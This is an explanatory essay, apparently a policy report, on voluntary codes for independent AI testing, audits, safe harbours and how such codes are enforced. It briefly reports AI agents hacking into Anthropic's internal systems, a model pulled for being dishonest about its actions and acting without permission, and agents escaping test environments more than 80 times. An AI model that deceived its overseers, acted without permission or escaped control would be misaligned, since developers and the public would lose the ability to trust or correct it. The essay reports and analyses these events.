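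Anthropic's protections are narrower. HackerOne listed Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme under the Gold Standard. Anthropic moved that programme into its bounty in May 2026, and the fields for both safe harbours are blank in the bounty's entry. The blanks don't prove that Anthropic rejected them, but the bounty's wording does conflict with HackerOne's standard on who judges good faith. Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. HackerOne holds that a company should not decide this alone, and that the two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to the accepted practices of security researchers. HackerOne also rules out withdrawing the protection retroactively.

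### Cathedral and Anthropic

This difference mattered in a public dispute in October 2026. Former members of DOGE, the disbanded US government cost-cutting office, had founded a cybersecurity startup called Cathedral a few months earlier. At the start of October, Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised *The Washington Post*'s reporting. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

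Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. In statements quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral maintained in its report that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with accepted practice in security research.

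Both could be right about the data, because they were using different standards. Under the practice Cathedral cited, a tester may look at only as much data as the proof requires. Anthropic's May policy similarly limits how far testers may exploit flaws, but it also requires them to avoid the content of any communications unless they come across it by accident. A tester who deliberately opened one internal message to prove that the flaw was serious could meet the first standard and break the second. If Anthropic had not changed its rules by October, Cathedral would have had trouble defending its staff's decision to open any message. The agents' own actions are harder to judge, because an agent may read a hundred messages that no person selected, and the policy doesn't specify whether that counts as an accident.

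Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure is potentially more serious, since a company can't investigate or repair a problem it doesn't know about. Anthropic's policy requires testers to report even accidental access to data. An outsider would have to compare Anthropic's logs with Cathedral's report to check the complaint, and the news coverage includes neither in full.

It is also unclear whether the May policy allowed this choice of target. The policy covers "Anthropic's systems", which may not include another company's software that holds Anthropic's data. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to these other products. However, the specific violation in the news reports is the incomplete disclosure, so Anthropic may have accepted the target.

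The codes also differ on who should settle such questions. Under its own policy, Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith, and if it decided against Cathedral, its promise not to sue would no longer apply. Under HackerOne's standard, the two companies would have to look to accepted practice, which Cathedral relied on in its defence. Neither code names a neutral person to decide, so each company could cite a published code to support its position.

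Cathedral and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to describe the incident as they did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies and benefits from an alarming story, while Anthropic was about to go public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings, considered them serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His assessment is a good reason to want such tests to continue, even if Cathedral broke the rules.

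### What a company cannot promise

Even if Anthropic had waived all its claims against Cathedral, the makers of the business software could still have sued, because they had their own rights and had not signed Anthropic's policy. HackerOne's AI safe harbour has the same limit, since it applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The support it promises against third parties may help a researcher in court, but it can't stop those parties from suing.

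A company's permission doesn't bind prosecutors, but it may still help, because it is hard to accuse someone of unauthorised access when the owner of the computer authorised it. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. But the policy defines good-faith research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover tests for bias or for dangerous biological advice. It is also only a policy, and Longpre and colleagues caution that guaranteed protection from criminal charges may require a statute.

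For some tests, a company's permission does not remove the legal risk. Certain images are illegal to generate in some countries whatever the purpose, so a researcher who checks whether an image model will produce them may commit a crime if it does. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for this kind of red-teaming and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

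## How organisations come to adopt a code

A voluntary code applies only to companies that choose to adopt it. HackerOne's safe harbour, for example, protects researchers only at companies that have adopted it. A company can adopt a code by signing a public pledge, joining an association, accepting a government's invitation or paying for certification. Only certification normally involves an outside check before the company can claim to comply.

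### A public pledge

A pledge is the quickest way to adopt a code. Company leaders agree on a short text and sign it in public, and their staff then work out what it requires. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed the White House Accord alongside President Trump. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, the AI business of SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

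The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
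3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The third layer requires an auditor to check only whether safeguards work as the company intended, not whether the company should have intended more. Suppose the developer in the virus example intends its classifiers to block only obvious requests for help, and they do. An auditor could truthfully report that they operate as intended, even if a student could get the same help by rephrasing the question. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

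The Accord also leaves open who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define an assessor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls and then assess them. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the auditor's tests have no detailed technical standards either. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

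These gaps could hurt careful auditors as well as the public. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible audit market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both the commentator and Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, have a commercial interest in stricter rules. But the rating agencies' experience before 2008 suggests that such undercutting is a real danger.

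The wording of the promise is also in dispute. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a former government negotiator, objects to the phrase "we believe each company should implement" and notes that the firmer "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. This is a fair reading of those sentences, but the Accord also ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Never hiring an outsider would plainly break that commitment, though hiring a friendly consultant for a week might satisfy it.

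### Membership of a forum

A company that joins an association usually has to qualify for membership, then helps to write the shared rules and applies them to its own work. In the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the signatories promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum within a week of the first pledges. They opened it to companies that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to take part in joint work.

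Members of the Frontier Model Forum have not agreed on a common rule for outside testing. In its 2025 report on the subject, the Forum acknowledges that members often differ in what they want from outside assessments and how they approach them. The report covers assessments "where appropriate" and leaves out broader AI auditing and checks on legal compliance, so a developer could follow it carefully without ever letting an auditor see its records.

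The AI Evaluator Forum's members are evaluators, and those that adopt the AEF-1 standard take on further obligations. SecureBio, for example, helped to write the standard, then adopted it and had to disclose that it was missing a fifth day with OpenAI's Astra model. Joining the Forum and adopting the standard appear to be separate decisions, since the Forum names particular members as early adopters.

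The two associations probably differ because their members have different interests. A shared minimum strengthens evaluators in negotiations, but a developer that agrees to one gives up some control over its release schedule. An association of developers would therefore be unlikely to volunteer for 20 business days of outside testing.

### A government invitation

A government can also design a scheme and invite companies to take part. President Trump did this in an executive order of 2 June 2026, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal agencies had 60 days to set up the scheme, which works as follows:

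1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality rules protect the developer's secrets.
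4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so the order itself would allow a developer to offer only two days. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Because only hacking ability counts, the model in the virus example might never qualify, however much biological information it could provide.

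Companies influenced these terms before anyone had to accept them. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributed the delay to industry complaints about overregulation. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The final compromise was much closer to the figure those officials wanted.

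The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, so an agency could not use that section as its legal basis for one. The clause doesn't remove any power an agency has under another law, and it can't stop Congress from passing a new law. Defense One also reported that the order forbids agencies to require licences for AI products, which overstates the clause.

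The order is public, but the detailed framework that companies accept was still confidential in September. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the President to ask for its release. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

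The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on them. But that reason doesn't apply to the general terms of the scheme, and the letter's signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. They also feared that the government could use the framework to restrict public access to a model. The order doesn't give the government that power, but outsiders who can't read the framework can't tell whether companies have agreed to delay a release when the government asks.

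### Certification

A company that wants a certificate pays an outsider to check its work against a written standard. AIUC, a company that insures AI agents and develops standards for them, recently announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the main American accounting body. It combines two such checks. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a company's controls over matters such as the security and privacy of customers' data. For certification under the AIUC-1 standard, testers examine how AI agents behave. Desai calls the offering a promising step, particularly because the testing is repeated every quarter.

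A software company that sells shops an AI agent for handling refunds would first agree with its assessors on which systems they will examine. An accountant might then check who can open customer records and what the company did after its last security incident. Testers would try to trick the agent into paying the wrong person or revealing somebody's address. The company would fix what they found and show the results to shops, which could rely on them instead of each doing an inspection. The testers would try again three months later, since the company might have replaced the underlying model.

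Quarterly tests are a sensible response to how quickly AI audits go out of date, although a lot can change in three months. Their narrow scope is a bigger limitation. A certificate for a refund agent is poor evidence about whether the underlying model could help somebody make a virus, and it may provide no evidence about models that a frontier developer uses only internally.

Certification doesn't remove conflicts of interest either, because the company still pays its assessor. Desai accepts that better methods can't guarantee credible results, and wants someone independent to review the assessors' work. She also warns that smaller firms may not be able to afford an expensive process. If buyers treated the certificate as essential, these firms could be shut out of the market even if their products were safe.

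### Four pledges compared

The 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the 2026 Accord and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 all cover outside testing. Their qualifiers largely determine how much such testing a company has to accept.

| Pledge | Promise on outside testing | Qualifier | What a signatory may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | External red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts" | Only "major public releases" of models more powerful than the company's current best | Testing of minor updates, weaker models and models for internal use |
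| Seoul, 2024 | Consider the results of outside evaluations, and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk | "As appropriate"; "if at all" | Any outside evaluation, if the company explains that outsiders play no part |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Work with an outsider who assesses the company's controls | "Auditor or evaluator"; "as intended" | Either an inspection of records or hands-on tests; a judgement on whether the controls are strong enough |
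| Paris Call, 2026 | Make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate advanced models, and publish the results | "Where appropriate"; only "non-sensitive" results | Tests the company considers inappropriate; results it considers sensitive |

The 2023 threshold can exclude a dangerous model. For example, the promise of external red-teaming would not apply to a small model that is weaker overall than its developer's flagship but much better at virology. Even for a model above the threshold, companies promised to give significant attention to biological and other risks only "where relevant" to its abilities and use. However, the 2023 signatories also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing for significant new models, and the Accord's four layers include no equivalent promise.

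At the Seoul summit, companies promised more about their own decisions than about outside checks. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *AI safety institutes form network* that sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce the risks enough. This is a serious promise because a company could have to give up an entire product to keep it. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider has to check whether a model has crossed them.

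The Accord's third layer requires every signatory to use some kind of outside assessor. It is firmer on this point than the Seoul commitments because it doesn't include the qualifier "where appropriate". It also calls for a check on how the company operates, whereas the 2023 promise of red-teaming concerned the models. A company could therefore meet the third layer's requirement by hiring an accountant with no red-teaming experience.

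Six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the Accord and the Paris Call, so they have promised an outside check of their controls and some outside evaluation of their models.

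ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the promises on testing, based on a statement from the French presidency. Signatories will collect non-sensitive results in a public repository, in standard formats. This could be an improvement on system cards, because readers could compare models without working out how each company had arranged its results. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

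The Next Web's report on the signing notes that outside testing is called for only "where appropriate" and that there are no deadlines or common risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

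Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" have legitimate uses. Correcting a model's spelling doesn't justify a week of a virologist's time, and publishing every test result would give away dangerous information. But the phrase also lets a company decide what is appropriate without telling anyone why. A code could instead require outside testing unless the company publishes a reason for skipping it. The Seoul wording comes fairly close, since a company that involves no outsiders is at least supposed to disclose that.

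### Why companies join

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members accept costs that the law doesn't impose, and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't use. The idea comes from environmental standards, but it also explains why an AI company might pay for a certificate.

Suppose being certified under a code would bring a company $5 million in extra sales. Meeting the standard would cost a careful company $3 million and a careless one $8 million, because the careless one has more to fix. Only the careful company gains by joining, so customers can treat the certificate as evidence that a company is careful. But if nobody checks, the careless company can join, fix nothing and still get the $5 million, at least until customers stop believing in the certificate. A successful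 code therefore needs demanding rules and some way of catching members who ignore them.

The AICPA and AIUC offering fits this theory quite well. The White House Accord doesn't, because nearly all the leading American developers signed it and there was no check on admission. A signature can't help a customer choose between Google and OpenAI. It may still improve the reputation of the whole industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasized this benefit when he said the commitments should give people more confidence in each lab's technology.

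Companies may also adopt a code to prevent a stricter law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, members of the public can campaign for regulation, but campaigning is costly. Companies move first, and can voluntarily improve their behaviour enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a law on AI audits would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains a net 6. If companies adopt a code worth 7, the law would add only 3, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. To prevent a campaign, companies therefore have to offer a code worth slightly more than 6. If a frightening incident makes people easier to organise and the cost of a campaign falls to 1, the code has to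 be worth more than 9.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals in the United States. Companies cut their emissions more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups. The model also implies that, under certain conditions, everybody gains when companies regulate themselves. In the example, the public gets slightly more than 6 without campaigning, compared with 6 from the law after paying for the campaign.

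That result depends on the public knowing what the code is worth. If people think the Accord is worth 7 when it is worth only 2, they will give up a law that would have added 8 to avoid a campaign that costs 4. This is a serious concern with AI audits, because the public may never see the auditors' reports, and a company's internal controls are much harder to measure than the smoke from a factory.

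A third reason to join is to influence a law that a company expects anyway. Companies said they intended the 2023 commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and a White House statement in Supply Chain Connect's *Tech Giants Pledge to Keep Artificial Intelligence Safe and Secure* called them "an important bridge to government action". The Accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which legislators could then copy. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses.

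One company can have all these motives at once, and they are hard to distinguish from outside. A developer that wants to prevent a law and one that wants to write it would both sign the Accord, but once a bill reached Congress, the first would oppose it and the second would ask for changes.

### The case for voluntary rules first

The main argument for starting with voluntary rules is that AI testing changes too quickly for legislation. The National Law Review article on the Accord argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, and that companies know things about their systems that regulators may not. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, for example, a large improvement appeared at 100 million tokens. Testers would have missed it under a law that limited each test to 10 million, though that limit might have seemed generous when legislators drafted it. Organisations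 can revise such a limit in a voluntary standard within weeks.

Voluntary rules also let organisations try competing methods before a legislature has to choose one. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as a young field with few qualified organisations and no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. If a law had required every developer to hire an outside auditor in 2023, there might not have been enough competent auditors.

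This argument is much stronger for technical methods than for independence and publication. Organisations can decide whether an auditor may own shares in the company it audits, or whether the public should see a summary of the findings, without waiting for better AI science. Medical journals and accountants had rules on such matters long before frontier AI existed, and the Accord's signatories could have borrowed some of them without specifying any test in advance.

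Critics also object that companies write codes they already comply with. Another article in the National Law Review reported that industry leaders saw the 2023 commitments as matching what the seven companies were already doing. Such a code shouldn't get credit for existing good practices, but it may still be useful because it makes abandoning them more embarrassing and gives newer companies something to copy.

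The same objection applies to only part of the Accord. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring note, so the first two layers probably required little of them. The third may have required more, because in early December the six companies were still promising to hire their external auditors by the end of the month.

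## What can enforce a code that no statute backs

One of the six companies could miss that deadline, or hire an auditor and then ignore the report. Since the Accord has no legal force, whether a company keeps its word depends on what else it could lose by breaking it.

### The price of a broken promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when C ≤ p × L, where C is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that a breach becomes known, and L is what the company would then lose in sales, investment, staff or legal penalties.

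Here is an example with invented figures. The developer of the virology model has promised outside testers 20 business days, but its sales team wants to give them 5. The other 15 days of launch delay would cost $10 million each, so C is $150 million. If there is a 30% chance that anybody finds out about a broken promise, discovery would have to cost the company at least $500 million (150 divided by 0.3) to make the promise worth keeping.

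Better detection lowers the loss needed to deter the company. With a 90% chance of discovery, a loss of about $167 million would be enough, but a loss below $150 million won't deter the company even if discovery is certain. A small fine or a week of bad press may therefore enforce a promise that costs little to keep, such as publishing a document on time, but not an expensive one.

Real managers are less calculating than this, and some would keep the promise because they fear what the model might do. Testing can also make business sense, because it catches faults that customers would hate. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was sometimes dishonest about its actions and went ahead without permission. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman treated this as a normal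 business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. Holding back a bad product probably cost OpenAI much less than holding back a good one would have. Competition makes any delay more expensive, because customers who leave in the meantime may not come back.

### Publicity and staff who speak out

Journalists, rivals and watchdog groups can publicise a broken promise if they can see both the promise and the breach. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's commitments with its published documents and concluded that some promised risk assessments were missing. The same method could not have revealed that a company had tested the wrong version of a model.

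To enforce a code, publicity also has to hurt the company. People who use a chatbot to write emails may not care how long a biologist spent testing it, and if every developer has similar failures, they may see no better company to switch to. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that when California sued OpenAI in November, the company's spokesperson objected that the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

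Critics of an AI company can face legal demands and risks to their careers. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes subpoenas that OpenAI sent to two groups, the Midas Project and Encode, after both had criticised its restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. That is a legitimate subject for a subpoena, but according to the Midas Project's founder, OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, which goes well beyond who funds it. A small group may also have to pay a lawyer to respond. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's tactics and said at the outset that doing so might put his whole career at risk.

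Employees like Achiam can raise p, the probability of discovery, more than any outsider because they know which tests the company skipped. Suppose discovery would cost the developer in the example $250 million. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is $75 million, so the developer breaks its promise. If staff are likely to talk and p rises to 0.7, the expected loss is $175 million, so the developer keeps its promise.

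An employee who speaks up about safety risks losing a salary and perhaps valuable shares, while the public gets most of the benefit. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably made that choice look harder, and NPR reports that California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from doing so.

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Breaking a voluntary code is usually legal, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, partly fixes this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and extends whistleblower protections. The largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports a breach of one is reporting a breach of the law. But the new protection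 is for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it covers what they tell public authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer who confided in an outside tester might not be protected.

### An evaluator that refuses

An evaluator can refuse to test a model on bad terms, but the developer can then turn to a less demanding evaluator. Based on the figures above, the developer saves $150 million by replacing a strict biology tester who insists on 20 days with one who accepts 5. The public may never hear about the refusal, because the system card will name only the tester who accepted.

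Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, so the outcome depends on "how much dignity" evaluators have. Even METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Kokotajlo proposes a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be.

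An evaluator loses less by withholding a clean endorsement than by refusing to work. SecureBio's disclosure of the missing day with Astra probably did OpenAI little harm, but OpenAI still let SecureBio test a newer version in October.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A code could also borrow from American securities law, which requires a listed company that changes its financial auditor to announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. If AI developers had to do the same, the public would at least know that the strict biology tester had left.

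### Expulsion from an industry body

An industry body can enforce its code by expelling members that break it, but only if membership is valuable and the other members are willing to vote against one of their own. Both conditions are hard to meet among frontier developers. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. If it expelled one of them, it would lose a third of its founders, and the expelled company could keep selling its models. The other two would benefit from their rival's embarrassment, so even a justified expulsion might look self-interested.

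The threat would be more effective against auditors, who could lose most of their clients if they lost their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's status. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, so the scheme would not be purely voluntary.

### Contracts, customers and insurers

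An evaluator that sues over a broken contract can usually recover very little, because damages generally cover only its own loss. If the developer cuts a 20-day test to 5 days, the biology tester loses at most the fee for 15 days, and an unpaid evaluator such as METR may have no financial loss. The tester could ask a court to order the developer to provide the missing days, but the model might be public before a judge heard the case.

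The two sides could instead agree in advance on a payment for each missing day. The tester always knows when access ends early, so p is close to 1, and a payment slightly above $10 million a day would change the developer's decision. The money should go to a third party, such as a research fund, so that the tester doesn't profit from a breach. However, courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above any loss the tester could suffer, and a developer with most of the bargaining power has little reason to sign such a clause. It might more readily accept a clause that lets the tester say publicly that it got less time than agreed.

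A large customer, such as a hospital group or a defence ministry, could refuse to buy a model without a satisfactory audit report. The developer would have to produce the report before getting paid, so it could hardly hide a missing audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with especially strong ones for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. Pressure from customers fails if no suitable supplier will accept an audit, or if the customer wants the most capable model regardless. It may also leave out models that the developer uses only internally, because the customer isn't buying those.

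An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer skips an audit, much as nuclear insurers have used peer ratings of power stations. To set a fair price, it needs to know how much audits reduce losses, but frontier AI has little claims history. The largest losses may be uninsurable. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits sue five AI developers, cites a warning from Anthropic's November share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond its policy limit.

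Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want frontier companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover for those risks. These changes would give more insurers a reason to ask about audits, though still only for the losses they cover.

### Board committees

A board can stop a release without having to prove anything in court. The White House Accord relies heavily on board committees for this. Such a committee needs the auditors' complete reports, which Brundage and colleagues recommend giving to boards even when the public gets a redacted version. It also needs directors secure enough to oppose the people who appointed them. If a company's founders control most of the votes, a director who blocks too many launches may not stay on the board for long.

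Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who ignore safety altogether. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allowed a suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked for a safety report might face a similar claim. They would be much harder to sue successfully if they had read the report and made a poor decision, because the law requires a good-faith effort at oversight, not a good result.

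A government can also require a company to set up a review committee in exchange for something the company wants. OpenAI needed clearance from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Companies rarely need such approval, so this can't be a general solution.

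### Deceptive promises and the California suit

Some general laws apply to promises that companies make voluntarily. Consumer-protection law is the most obvious example, because it forbids businesses to mislead the public about what they do. Since the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission has used this principle against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Most of those cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom decided how far the principle extends.

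The California Supreme Court came close to the subject of voluntary codes in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). An activist had sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court held that these were commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection than political speech, and let the suit proceed. Nike then settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

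On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the same state law, the Unfair Competition Law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the July attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. The state brings a second claim, for public nuisance, which alleges that OpenAI's testing is a danger to the community at large and doesn't depend on any promise.

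The allegation about internal policies is the most relevant to voluntary codes. A company doesn't deceive people just by breaking a private rule they have never heard of. But if it has told the public that its safeguards are strong, the broken rule can be evidence that it knew they weren't.

OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR reported that OpenAI had earlier admitted to not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission helps the state, which must still prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over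 Alleged Safety Failures*.

During the investigation, OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Watchdogs had not uncovered this, and the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. But the state's power to demand information has limits. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

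The possible penalties are hard to estimate because they depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, far less than the $150 million in the earlier example. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, and OpenAI's statements reached a very large audience. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than the penalties.

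Suits like this may discourage companies from making promises. California's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. If the company had never described its secure testing environments, it could not have misled anyone about them, though the nuisance claim would remain. Other companies' lawyers may well advise them to publish less and use vaguer words.

### False statements about a safety framework

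SB 53 makes this kind of silence harder. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with it. When they release a new model, their reports must also describe any part third-party evaluators played. The law doesn't oblige a developer to hire the biology tester in the example, but it would take a legal risk if it exaggerated what the tester had done.

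Legislators weakened the rule before passing it. They exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The maximum is now $1 million, according to BillTrack50.

Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* describes one dispute under this law, the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. A framework OpenAI published in May 2026 calls for it to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each danger should get a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

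OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the May document explains how its practices fit the regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra the older policy's highest rating. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy has no separate assessment of that danger. The dispute may also depend on whether OpenAI promised to publish the levels or only to assign them.

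If the Midas Project is right and each of the three releases counts as one violation, OpenAI could owe up to $3 million. A penalty of that size should be enough to make a company write down four risk levels, which takes little work, but it would not make a company delay a launch by 15 days.

### Investors and injured people

Securities law lets investors sue over false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. This especially matters to Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public, because a company can be liable for a material misstatement in its share-sale filing even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Candid warnings, such as Anthropic's about insurance, make it harder for investors to argue that they didn't know the risks.

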